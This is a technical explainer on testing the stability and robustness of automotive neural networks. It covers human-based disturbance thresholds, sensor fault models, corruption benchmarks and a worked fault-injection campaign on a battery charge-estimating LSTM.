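The visual change between two images is scored from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus the "visual information fidelity", an existing image-quality score that is 1 when the altered image is as good as the original. Eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and brightness, were selected using a checklist of hazards in computer vision.

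About 2,000 people saw images for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For each kind of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image. They sorted the pairs by amount of visual change and used a statistical test to find where people's accuracy began to fall. Accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84 for frost, but only up to 0.48 for random shifts of colour.

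Hu and colleagues turn each threshold into two requirements. Within the range of changes that people tolerate, the network must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. It must also give the same answer as it gave for the original image as often as it does for the slightest changes. Engineers can test this second requirement without knowing the right answers. Accuracy can stay the same even when some answers change. In a small illustration with three photographs, a common classifier called ResNet50 was right a third of the time both before and after changes in brightness, but its answer changed for one in six of the altered images.

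None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some came close, such as ResNet50, whose accuracy fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent with added noise. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, one network kept only 88.8 per cent of its answers when the contrast changed, against a required 99.1 per cent. The researchers were not surprised by the results, because nobody had trained the networks on such a wide range of changes.

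The method gives a reasoned answer to a question engineers often settle by guesswork. But both requirements are averages over many images, so a network could pass while failing on every child in a dark coat, if such images were rare in the test set. The thresholds also apply only to the task and kind of image tested. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on the blurrier CIFAR-10 images. For brightness, the paper gives 0.8 in the text and 0.87 in its results table, so anyone reusing the figures should check the data.

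Human vision can show which disturbances a car's network should tolerate, but the permitted change in a distance estimate still has to come from a braking calculation like the one above. People are also a questionable standard in fog, where they see badly and drivers would most like the car to see better than they do.

### Networks that are too stable

A network that outputs "empty road" for every image is useless, but it has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and an unlimited safe radius, so it passes every stability requirement. Networks with good test scores can have a milder form of this fault, where the output sometimes stays the same when it should change.

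Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a change "nuisance" if the right answer stays the same and "semantic" if it does not. They argue that networks are too sensitive to nuisance changes and too insensitive to semantic ones. To show this insensitivity, they built an image classifier that can run backwards, with an error rate close to that of ordinary networks. Its last layer contains the scores for 1,000 classes, along with many other values that play no part in the classification. They combined the scores from one image with the other values from a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but received exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 classes. They achieved nearly the same effect on an ordinary network. These pictures are artificial and the changes had no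 size limit, so the experiment does not show how often a camera would deliver such an image.

Training for stability can make the problem worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images of handwritten digits so that people would read a different digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested these images on a network mathematically proven to keep the original label for at least 87 per cent of the test images under any such change. On 100 digits altered by a program, the network kept the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people's reading of the altered digit only 63 per cent of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but the guarantee was useful only if a change of 0.4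 never turned one digit into another.

The networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even a network trained for changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than one with no such training. Tramèr and colleagues worked only with digits because nobody could yet make networks for more complex images withstand large changes, but their warning about measures applies more widely. They showed that replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can be a change of the same L2 size as noise that nobody notices. They also proved that finding a measure that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

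ISO/IEC makes a similar distinction between noise and informative change, but a slip in the published text obscures it. The standard defines stability and sensitivity in the usual way, as opposites. According to the note on stability, a more stable network is less likely to change its output when the input changes are noise. But according to the note on sensitivity, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". By the standard's own definition, such a network should be more likely to change them. The 2022 draft correctly described sensitivity as responding to informative change. An editor probably carried over "less likely" from the note on stability.

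ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 describes sensitivity as, among other things, the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood when the inputs vary. Good sensitivity in that sense is close to low sensitivity in Part 2. This adds to the confusion, so engineers should write out the formula and its limits instead of asking for "low sensitivity".

Engineers can rule out a constant output by pairing each stability requirement with a requirement that the output respond to meaningful changes in the input. For the distance estimate, the second requirement could be that the estimate shall fall by at least 4 metres when the car ahead is 5 metres closer. A network that always outputs 30 metres meets the stability requirement but fails this one.

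Such a pair can also be impossible to satisfy. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothing may differ from the road behind by no more than 0.02 in any pixel. A permitted disturbance can then turn the image with the pedestrian into the image of the empty road, so no network can detect the pedestrian and also keep its answer under every permitted disturbance. The engineers have to either use a camera with less noise, so that they can lower the limit, or exclude such scenes from the input domain and cover them with another sensor.

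## Choosing which input disturbances to inject

A stability requirement covers only the disturbances it specifies. A network that tolerates a change of 0.02 in every pixel may still miss a pedestrian behind a raindrop on the lens. The tester therefore needs a list that represents the disturbances that can appear in the sensor data anywhere in the input domain.

One practical way to list disturbances is to follow the signal from the road through the air, the lens, the sensor chip and the software that combines data from several sensors to the network, noting what can change at each stage. Comparing the list with the attributes of the input domain, such as weather and light level, then reveals gaps. Wang and colleagues distinguish accidental corruption of data from deliberate attacks. The list starts with accidental corruption because every car will encounter it, and testers then add a search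 for the worst possible change.

### Four ways a sensor reading can go wrong

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that estimates battery charge, using four typical sensor failure modes from Table D.9 in Part 5 of ISO 26262. The formulas below are a simple way to inject each one into a series of readings x(t) from time t₀ onwards. The example is a distance sensor with a range of 0 to 200 metres.

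| Failure mode | Injected reading x′(t) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | c, a value the sensor cannot validly give | 250 metres |
| Offset | x(t) + b | Every reading 2 metres too long |
| Stuck within range | x(t₀) | The reading stays at 30 metres |
| Oscillation | x(t) + A sin(2πf(t − t₀) + φ) | The reading swings 2 metres either way |

The tester can set the size of an offset directly, but the error from a stuck signal depends on how much the true value changes during the fault. If the gap to the car ahead shrinks by 5 metres a second, a reading that sticks for 2 seconds ends up 10 metres too long. If the gap is constant, the same fault causes no error. The tester therefore chooses how long the signal sticks, and has to start the fault while the signal is changing.

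An oscillation can also have no effect. If the software reads the sensor ten times a second and the tester injects a 5 Hz oscillation with φ = 0, every reading falls where the sine wave crosses zero, and the disturbed run is identical to the reference run. The tester can avoid this by varying φ.

The four modes also call for different expected results. The stability formula suits a small offset, because the output should hardly move. But the software should reject a reading of 250 metres from a sensor with a 200-metre range, whether or not the output stays steady. Skoglund and colleagues match plausibility checks to out-of-range signals and offsets, comparison of redundant inputs to offsets and stuck signals, and comparison between sensors to offsets and oscillation. A stuck signal is hard to detect without a second source, because each reading looks plausible on its own. Tests should therefore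 record both how far the output moved and whether any check detected the fault.

Skoglund and colleagues held single bits of the readings at 0 or 1 and related this to the stuck signals in the table. This is a different fault model from a stuck signal, because the reading's other bits keep changing.

All of these are malfunctions. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, also returns fewer usable points in heavy rain, even though nothing in it has failed. This is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, so the list also needs to include disturbances that don't appear in any table of sensor failures.

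### Cameras, lidar and radar

The next table extends the list to the sensors that observe the road. Sizes are in physical units where possible, so that engineers can compare them with the limits of the input domain.

| Disturbance | How to inject it | Unit for its size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Add a new random number to each pixel of each image | Standard deviation of the pixel value |
| Dead pixels | Set the same pixels to 0 in every image | Number and position |
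| Blur | Replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours | Width of the average |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | Mix the image x with a picture of dirt d: (1 − α)x + αd | Area, opacity α, duration |
| Glare | Add a bright patch and cut off values above 1 | Brightness, area |
| Rain, snow or fog | Compute the effect from the distance to each object, for every sensor | Millimetres per hour, visibility in metres |
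| Lost frame | Leave the image out | Number of frames |
| Frozen or late frame | Replace x(t) with x(t₀) or x(t − τ) | Milliseconds |
| Misaligned sensors | Rotate, shift or delay one sensor's data relative to the other's | Degrees, centimetres, milliseconds |
| Missing or false lidar points | Delete points at random or in a whole sector, or add random ones | Share of points, degrees of view |
| Weak or false radar echoes | Reduce the strength of echoes, or add echoes without an object | Decibels, number of echoes |

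For some entries, the vehicle determines what counts as small. The braking example in the previous section left 0.75 metres for errors caused by disturbances, a distance a car covers in 54 milliseconds at 50 km/h. At 30 images a second, an image that arrives one frame late makes a stationary obstacle appear 0.46 metres too far away. A delay of two frames increases the error to 0.93 metres, which exceeds the allowance. A camera that is half a degree off its intended angle shifts an object 50 metres away by 0.44 metres relative to the lidar points, nearly the width of a pedestrian.

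How long a disturbance stays in one place matters as much as its size. Noise that changes with every image largely cancels out over several images, but a drop on the lens can cover the same pedestrian for seconds. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), a tool for testing driver assistance systems, therefore treats drops and snowflakes on the lens as particles with a position, size and speed, so they drift across the image from frame to frame instead of flickering.

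A list of disturbances compiled without recording real driving will miss some causes. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded about 700 kilometres of winter driving around Beijing with a camera, a lidar and two radars. Speed bumps and uneven roads put the camera and lidar out of alignment, and large temperature differences on snowy days clouded the image with mist. They note that existing synthetic benchmarks leave out frozen lenses and snow-covered cars. No filter on the camera image can produce a snow-covered car, because the object itself has changed.

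### When the disturbance changes the right answer

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image disturbance from the literature and kept 32. They rejected rotation, shearing and mirroring because these can distort the scene so much that even a person could not give a valid driving command. Steering differently in a mirrored image, for instance, is not an error. They also dropped one kind of blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per image, while a simulator running at 30 images a second allows 33.3.

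They kept sideways shifts of the image for their lane-keeping tests, which were among the most damaging disturbances. The car completed only 20 per cent of its drives in one simulator and 64 per cent in another. These failures are hard to interpret because a shifted image could mean that the camera has moved on its mount, in which case the steering should stay the same, or that the car has moved in its lane, in which case the steering should change. The network cannot distinguish the two from one image. Engineers should decide which event the disturbance represents and, if no network could recognize that event, require a calibration check instead of a stable output.

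Dirt poses the same problem on a smaller scale. A spot of mud over the sky in the image leaves the right answer unchanged, but a spot over the whole pedestrian hides them from the camera. "Empty road" is still wrong because the pedestrian is still there, but the network cannot be expected to detect them. In such cases the expected result might be a warning that the view is blocked.

### Setting the severity steps

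Most tools offer five levels of severity. Lambertenghi and colleagues set theirs by eye, increasing each disturbance until they could no longer understand the scene, taking the level just below as the maximum and dividing the range into five equal steps. For *PerturbationDrive*, three assessors did this independently, and the limit was the point where a person could no longer confidently infer what the driver should do. That criterion is better, but the panel was small. Hu and colleagues used answers from about 2,000 people to set limits for eight kinds of change. The steps are also equal only in the filter's setting, so going from step 4 to step 5 may do far more damage than going from step 1 to step 2.

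A larger drawback is that such steps have no physical unit. If the input domain includes fog with visibility down to 100 metres, an engineer cannot tell whether "severity 3" falls within that range. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic data set, instead applies fog to camera and lidar data at three calibrated densities. It leaves radar data undisturbed by design, and its developers want any result confirmed on real measurements.

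Even tests with real water can apply the wrong amount of rain. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from CARISSMA, an outdoor test site with artificial rain. Settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. In their own tests, the rain was uneven across an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres at a single setting. A car that passes at a nominal 50 millimetres an hour may therefore have faced more than a third less rain than that.

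Xia and colleagues also describe an experiment by Montalban and colleagues in which the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour. This was probably because the stronger setting used different nozzles, which produced different drops. Testers who run only the strongest step assume that every milder one does less harm. Running all the steps takes more work but tests that assumption.

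### Why pixel noise cannot stand in for fog

Noise is the easiest disturbance to inject, so it is tempting to let it represent all the others. The usual physical model of fog shows why this fails. For a pixel that shows an object at distance r, it gives

x′ = x e^(−βr) + A(1 − e^(−βr))

where A is the brightness of the fog and β its density, roughly 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre. A pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 55 per cent of the contrast with the background, and one 60 metres away keeps only 17 per cent. The change in each pixel depends on the distance and is closely tied to the change in its neighbours.

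Pixel noise has neither property. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 affects near and distant objects alike, and because it varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging over a 20-by-20 patch reduces its standard deviation to 0.001. A network that averages neighbouring pixels can therefore remove most of it. Averaging does not remove the effect of fog, because fog reduces the contrast of all 400 pixels together.

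Fog also affects several sensors at once. Lidar light crosses it twice, so if the fog weakens this light at the same rate, an echo from 60 metres away has less than 3 per cent of its strength in clear air. A test that adds fog to the camera image but leaves the lidar data clean creates a situation that cannot occur, and a network that combines both sensors may pass by relying on the lidar. Fog affects radar less, although Xia and colleagues note that rain can scatter and weaken its signal.

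Noise changes an image mainly at high spatial frequencies, from one pixel to the next, while fog and reduced contrast act mainly at low ones, across large areas. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that training image classifiers with added noise made them more robust to all the kinds of noise tested and to many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and low contrast. An engineer who tests only with noise could therefore approve a change that makes the car perform worse in fog. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that, in earlier work, adding random low-frequency patterns during training also reduced performance in fog, because it destroyed the natural statistics of the images.

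### What the corruption benchmarks show

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed set of disturbances to a public data set, so that researchers can compare networks. The idea goes back to ImageNet-C, a set of altered web photographs. *DRIVE-C* (2026) uses real footage from onboard cameras, because web photographs lack the viewpoint and motion of such footage.

A widely used test for 3D object detection applies 27 corruptions to camera and lidar data, each at five severities. The corruptions cover weather, sensor faults, motion, changes to the objects and misalignment. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C are the corrupted versions of the driving data sets KITTI and nuScenes. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for its own detector, RoboDistill, and several older ones. The table shows part of its nuScenes-C results.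 The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms.

| Disturbance | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) | RoboDistill (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.65 | 59.28 | 70.52 |
| Snow | 5.73 | 55.90 | 69.00 |
| Fog | 32.76 | 43.78 | 68.00 |
| Gaussian noise, camera | 15.04 | – | 67.90 |
| Gaussian noise, lidar | – | 45.79 | 59.90 |
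| Part of the lidar's view lost | – | 20.84 | 47.34 |
| Camera and lidar out of step in time | – | – | 59.87 |

Snow nearly disables the camera-only detector, while the lidar-only detector loses far more in fog than in snow. Combining the sensors helps greatly in bad weather, but the combined detector still loses 23 points when part of the lidar's view is missing and 11 when the sensors are out of sync. These faults get less attention than rain and snow, though a loose connector or a wrong time stamp could cause them on a clear day.

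Each of these scores is an average over the five severities, so a score of 60 could come from a detector that scores 70 at four levels and 20 at the fifth. The scores measure accuracy, not stability. The severities have no physical unit, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Their row for faulty motion compensation also contains identical values for KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, although the two use different data and metrics, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

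Benchmark names are also ambiguous. In *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization* (2025), KITTI-C refers to 13 corruptions of camera images, while in *Robo3D* (2023) it refers to a set of corrupted lidar data. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) uses a version of nuScenes-C with six corruptions at three severities. A supplier's claim of "68 on nuScenes-C" is hard to interpret unless the supplier states which version it used.

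Engineers also cannot shorten their list by copying a ranking from another test. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that synthetic snow hardly affected a network that labels each pixel of an image. Snow cut the lane-keeping system's success rate to 30 per cent in one simulator, but only to 96 per cent in the other. Higher contrast cut it to 90 per cent in the first simulator and 52 per cent in the second.

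### Whether synthetic disturbances predict real ones

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared synthetic corruptions with real ones using networks that label each pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear-weather images. They scored each network once on 15 synthetic corruptions and once on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. They set the synthetic corruptions to the middle severity because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong.

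They then calculated the correlation between the two scores across the networks, which would be 1 if the scores lay exactly on a rising straight line.

| Synthetic | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicts performance in real snow well, even though the two look different to a person. Synthetic fog accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation between networks in real fog (0.349 squared), and a picture of frost laid over the image is a better predictor. One likely reason is that the synthetic fog ignores distance, which is central to the physical model above. The poor result for night is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

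Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, and that researchers need not photograph bad weather. The average supports their conclusion about comparisons reasonably well, though some of the correlation may only reflect that better networks score higher on everything. The correlation is not enough for a safety requirement, because it shows which of two networks is likely to do better in real fog, but not whether either is good enough. An engineer who has to show that a car detects pedestrians at a visibility of 100 metres still needs recordings from real fog.

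### Training on the disturbances used for testing

Adding disturbed images to the training data usually raises the test score and can have wider benefits. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their pixel-labelling network on disturbed images and then tested it in a simulator's own weather. Its score, the overlap between predicted and true areas, rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. The lane-keeping system's success rate in fog rose from 14 to 57 per cent, although its steering became less smooth in most conditions.

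Some of this gain may have come from the additional scenes and roads used in retraining, since performance in clear weather improved as well. The researchers compared the retrained networks only with the originals, not with networks retrained on the same scenes without disturbances. The simulator's fog was also not entirely new to the retrained networks, because the training disturbances included synthetic fog. All of the weather was simulated.

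RoboDistill's results need the same caution. Song and colleagues trained its image component on driving images altered with the benchmark's own corruption types, at all five severities. Compared with a general-purpose version of the component, this raised the KITTI-C score in rain from 56.76 to 86.81. The general-purpose version had been trained on neither the corruptions nor the driving images, so the comparison can't show how much of the 30-point gain came from each. With a thinned-out lidar scan, which image training can do little about, the gain was 0.8 points. Song and colleagues describe the corruptions as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data, but the image component had been trained on the same types.

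Engineers can guard against this by keeping entire types of disturbance out of the training data. Holding back only one severity of a filter is not enough, because the network may have learned to undo that filter. If training uses noise, blur and synthetic rain, for example, the test could use fog computed from distance, drifting drops on the lens and some real recordings. If the score rises on the familiar disturbances but not on the new ones, the network has probably adapted to the training filters and would improve little on the road.

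## Running an injection campaign: a battery charge estimator worked through

With a stability requirement and a list of disturbances, an engineer can run a fault injection campaign, a planned series of test runs, each with one fault. The procedure is easiest to follow on a small network, such as the battery charge estimator that Skoglund and colleagues tested at the Swedish research institute RISE. The estimator has three kinds of input and one output, so a reader can check much of what happened by hand.

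### The steps of a campaign

1. Fix the model. Freeze the weights, the scaling of the inputs and the software version, and store them with the results.
2. Record a reference run. Feed recorded inputs through the network without a fault and store every output. Then repeat the run. If the two differ, the campaign cannot detect effects smaller than that difference.
3. Inject one fault. Log its type, place, start and duration, and the value before and after.
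4. Compare the outputs with the reference run.
5. Classify the outcome.
6. Repeat with other faults and at other operating points, such as other temperatures and charge levels.
7. Report the results by region of the input domain.

Injecting one fault per run lets the tester tell which fault caused a change, but it misses faults that do harm only in combination. The log matters because other researchers often cannot reproduce fault injection experiments, as Benkendorf, Ganahl and Munaro (2025) complain in *An ISO 26262-Derived Evaluation Methodology for Automated Fault Injection Test Case Generators*. Some tools write the log automatically. For example, PyTorchALFI, described in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023), injects faults into weights and neurons and saves each fault's location with the original and altered values.

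For step 5, the tester needs a limit from the stability requirement on how far a fault may move the charge estimate. The table uses an assumed limit of 5 percentage points.

| Outcome | How to recognize it |
|---|---|
| Inactive | The fault left the input as it was |
| Tolerated | The input changed, and the estimate moved by 5 points or less |
| Detected | The estimate moved by more than 5 points, and a check raised an alarm |
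| Silent | The estimate moved by more than 5 points, and no check raised an alarm |
| Crash | The program stopped or gave no estimate |

Silent failures, which engineers call silent data corruption, are especially dangerous because the rest of the car keeps using the wrong number. *TensorFI* (2020) also finds them by comparison with a reference run, but it corrupts the results of a network's internal operations and assumes that the inputs are correct. Inactive faults need their own row because counting them as tolerated makes the network look more stable than it is.

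### The estimator and its 372 faults

A battery's state of charge is the percentage of its capacity that remains. The car uses it to predict range and to prevent overcharging. No sensor measures it directly, so conventional software estimates it by adding up the current flowing in and out and by looking up the charge that matches the battery's voltage at rest. If the estimate is too low, charging may continue after the battery is full. In extreme cases, overcharging leads to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself until it catches fire.

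Wong, Bosello and colleagues (2021), in *Li-Ion Batteries State-of-Charge Estimation Using Deep LSTM*, built and trained the network that RISE tested. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series of measurements step by step and keeps a running memory c:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here g(t) is new content computed from the latest measurements and the network's previous state. The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step to set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. The network takes 300 steps of voltage, current and temperature, 0.1 seconds apart, and returns one estimate for those 30 seconds. It computes each estimate independently, so a fault that lasts one second can affect at most two estimates.

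The measurements come from *LG 18650HG2 Li-ion Battery Data* (2020), for which Kollmeyer, Vidal and colleagues tested a single new battery cell in a thermal chamber. The software scales each input to between 0 and 1, using its smallest and largest values, before passing it to the network. In the campaign's data, recorded at 25 °C, the scaled temperature stays close to 1, probably because the scale also covers the colder cycles, at 0 and 10 °C, on which Wong and colleagues trained the network.

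Skoglund and colleagues injected their faults into the scaled readings. The computer stores each reading as 64 bits, and they held one bit at 0 or 1 throughout the discharge cycle. They used bits 3 to 64 of three inputs, with two stuck values for each bit, which gives 62 × 3 × 2 = 372 faults. Testing every pair would take about 69,000 runs, and every group of three more than eight million, so a tester who wants to study combinations soon has to test only a sample of them.

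They compared each estimate y′ with the estimate y from the reference run in two ways. The absolute deviation |y′ − y| applies to a single estimate. The root mean squared error (RMSE) condenses all n estimates in a cycle into one number:

RMSE = √( Σ(y′ − y)² / n )

They set no limit for either measure, so their results show which faults have the largest effect but not which ones a car could tolerate.

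They left out bits 1 and 2 because faults there might produce numbers large enough to trigger exceptions in the program. A fault in bit 2 could do this, since it can turn 0.8 into about 1.4 × 10³⁰⁸. But bit 1 is the sign, so a fault there only turns 0.8 into −0.8. A car maker also needs to know whether a fault can stop the program, so a campaign should include both bits and record any crash as an outcome.

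### Which faults changed the estimate

Voltage faults changed the estimates most, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. The size of the change in the readings does not explain this order. When Skoglund and colleagues held bits at 0, the temperature readings changed more than the voltage or current readings, but the temperature faults changed the estimates least.

The order makes physical sense. Voltage is closely linked to charge, which is why conventional software uses it too. A scaled temperature forced to 0 may look like a cold battery, which the network had seen in training.

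For faults that held a bit at 1, Skoglund and colleagues also plotted the deviation against the battery's charge. Each input had its largest effect in a different charge range.

| Input | Most damaging bit held at 1 | Charge at which the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Bit 11 | Below about 44 per cent |
| Current | Bit 12 | Above about 72.6 per cent |
| Temperature | Bit 12 | Below 32.9 per cent |

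A tester who injected the voltage fault only when the battery was fully charged would have missed the fault's worst effect, which is why the procedure includes the last step.

### What a stuck bit does to a number

A 64-bit number consists of a sign (bit 1), an exponent (bits 2 to 12) and a significand (bits 13 to 64). For ordinary values, it stands for

x = ±(1 + m) × 2^(E − 1023)

where E is the whole number stored in the exponent bits and m is the fraction stored in the significand. For example, 0.8 is 1.6 × 2⁻¹, so E is 1022. Bit 12 adds 1 to E, bit 11 adds 2 and bit 10 adds 4. Holding bit 12 at 1 therefore doubles the number if the bit was 0 and does nothing if it was already 1. In the same way, bit 11 can multiply the number by 4 and bit 10 by 16.

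Skoglund and colleagues use such bit patterns to explain their charge ranges. The worked values below follow from the number format and are not from their paper.

| Reading | Bits 10, 11 and 12 | Bit 10 held at 1 | Bit 11 held at 1 | Bit 12 held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

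Bits 11 and 12 are 1 and 0 for values between 0.5 and 1. The paper says they are 0 and 1 for all values below 0.5, but this is true only down to 0.25. Between 0.125 and 0.25 both bits are 0, as the row for 0.2 shows. The paper also says bits 3 to 10 are 1 for every value between 0 and 1, but this is true only down to 0.125. The researchers saw no effect when they held these bits at 1, so practically no reading in their cycle can have been below 0.125. Those 24 faults, eight for each input, were therefore inactive and are not evidence of stability.

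The correction matters for detection. Suppose a check rejects every scaled reading above 1. With bit 11 held at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which the check catches, but a reading of 0.2 becomes 0.8, which it misses. The same fault could set off an alarm at a moderately low voltage and go unnoticed as the voltage falls further. On a scale from 2.5 to 4.2 volts, the missed error would make a nearly empty cell at 2.84 volts look like a well-charged one at 3.86.

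Such a check never catches a bit held at 0, because this fault can only make a positive number smaller. Holding any of bits 3 to 9 at 0 divides a typical reading by at least 256, so the change is nearly as large as the reading itself. Temperature readings changed most because they were the largest, staying close to 1 throughout.

The bit patterns also explain the voltage result, but not the temperature result. Holding bit 11 at 1 has no effect on scaled voltages between 0.5 and 1, and the voltage falls below 0.5 only as the battery discharges. If the scaled temperature stays between 0.5 and 1, holding bit 12 at 1 doubles it throughout the cycle, yet the fault degrades the estimate most below 32.9 per cent charge. Since the input error is nearly constant, the network itself seems to react more strongly to temperature when the battery is low. The temperature result is therefore more useful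 to a tester looking for sensitive regions than the voltage result, which occurs because the fault becomes active partway through the cycle.

### Dividing the output change by the input change

The damaging exponent faults are large. If inputs from 0 to 1 represent 2.5 to 4.2 volts, a stuck bit that turns 0.8 into 1.6 makes a cell at 3.86 volts appear to be at 5.22 volts, an error of 1.36 volts. Vidal, Kollmeyer and colleagues (2020), in *Robust xEV Battery State-of-Charge Estimator Design Using a Feedforward Deep Neural Network*, chose errors similar to those of real sensors in electrified vehicles on the market: 4 millivolts, 110 milliamperes and 5 °C. The voltage error from the stuck bit is 340 times as large as theirs. Min (2025), however, reported in the Euronews article *Your electric car doesn’t use AI for battery charging yet* that "even minor corruptions" of the input threw the estimate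 off. Skoglund told her that the tests had shown the network to be "really not that robust".

An estimate that moves a long way after such a jump does not prove that the network is unstable, because a real change in voltage ought to change the estimate. To measure sensitivity, the tester has to divide the output change by the input change:

S = RMSE of the estimates / RMSE of the readings

Skoglund and colleagues plotted both errors relative to the reference run but did not divide one by the other. In their results with bits held at 0, faults changed the temperature readings more than the voltage readings, but the temperature faults changed the estimates less. For changes of this size, the network is therefore less sensitive to temperature than to voltage per unit of scaled input.

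Invented figures for a voltage input show how much it can matter to divide the change in the estimate by the change in the input. Suppose the stuck bit changes the scaled reading by 0.8 and the estimate by 16 points, which is 20 points per unit. If an error of 4 millivolts, or about 0.0024 on the same scale, changes the estimate by 0.5 points, the ratio is more than 200 points per unit. The small error changes the estimate less but reveals sensitivity about ten times as high. A large fault can hide this partly because an LSTM's gates cannot go above 1. Once a fault has pushed a gate to its limit, a larger fault has no further effect on that gate. A campaign should therefore include errors of several sizes, perhaps 4, 40 and 400 millivolts, in both directions.

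The RISE campaign did include small changes, made by faults in the significand. For a reading between 0.5 and 1, a fault in bit 13 changes the value by 0.25 when it is active, and the effect halves with each further bit. Bit 20 changes it by about 0.002, or 3.3 millivolts on the same voltage scale, which is close to Vidal and colleagues' figure for a real sensor. Skoglund and colleagues found that the effect on the estimate fell steeply along the significand. They give no separate figure for bit 20, but the trend suggests that the network tolerates realistic voltage errors, which is a more favourable result than the one in the news.

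The number of harmless faults means little by itself. Of the 62 tested bits, the 45 from bit 20 onwards cause changes of less than 0.002. A supplier could truthfully report that most injected faults had hardly any effect, but this would mainly reflect how computers store numbers.

### Deviation, error and short peaks

Deviation from the reference run differs from error against the true charge, because the undisturbed network already has an error. Wong and colleagues report an RMSE of 1.57 percentage points for it at 25 °C. If the true charge is 20 per cent and the reference run gives 22, the estimate is 2 percentage points too high even without any disturbance.

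| Disturbed estimate | Deviation from the reference run | Error against the true charge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | 0 |
| 15 | −7 | −5 |
| 29 | +7 | +9 |

The first fault happens to correct the network's error. The other two have equally large deviations but different errors, in opposite directions. A campaign should report both quantities, because the deviation isolates the effect of the fault, while the error shows whether the car can still rely on the estimate.

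The sign of the error matters as well, because Skoglund and colleagues associate underestimated charge with the most severe hazard, a battery that releases gas into the passenger compartment. Both of their measures discard the sign, so the published results do not show which faults lead to underestimates. Their plots by charge level also cover only bits held at 1, which raise the reading. A higher voltage normally means a fuller battery, so the voltage faults in those plots may mostly have caused overestimates. But the network might behave differently at scaled readings above 1, which it never saw in training, and only signed results could show which happened.

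An average over a whole cycle can hide a short failure. A discharge of 6,000 seconds gives 200 estimates. If 190 of them are unchanged and ten are wrong by 20 points, the RMSE is only 4.5 points, although the estimate was useless for five minutes. Real estimators also have peak errors well above their averages. Singirikonda and Obulesu (2023) added errors of the same size as Vidal and colleagues' to their data and obtained an RMSE of 1.14 per cent but a maximum error of 6.65 per cent. *Toward Enhanced State of Charge Estimation of Lithium-ion Batteries* reports a test with biased readings in which an estimator had an RMSE of 0.59 per cent and a maximum error of 4.33 per cent. The same paper treats errors within 5 per cent as satisfactory, a limit that Singirikonda and Obulesu's estimator would exceed at its peak.

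Even the maximum does not show whether an estimate keeps jumping up and down. Total variation measures this by adding up the absolute changes from each estimate to the next. *A virtual sensor fusion approach for state of charge estimation* (2025) compares a neural estimator on its own with the same estimator combined with a Kalman filter, a standard method for blending a model's predictions with measurements. The combination had an RMSE about 19 per cent higher, so a tester who looked only at RMSE would choose the neural estimator on its own, but the combination's total variation was more than 80 per cent lower.

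### Sensor faults and memory faults

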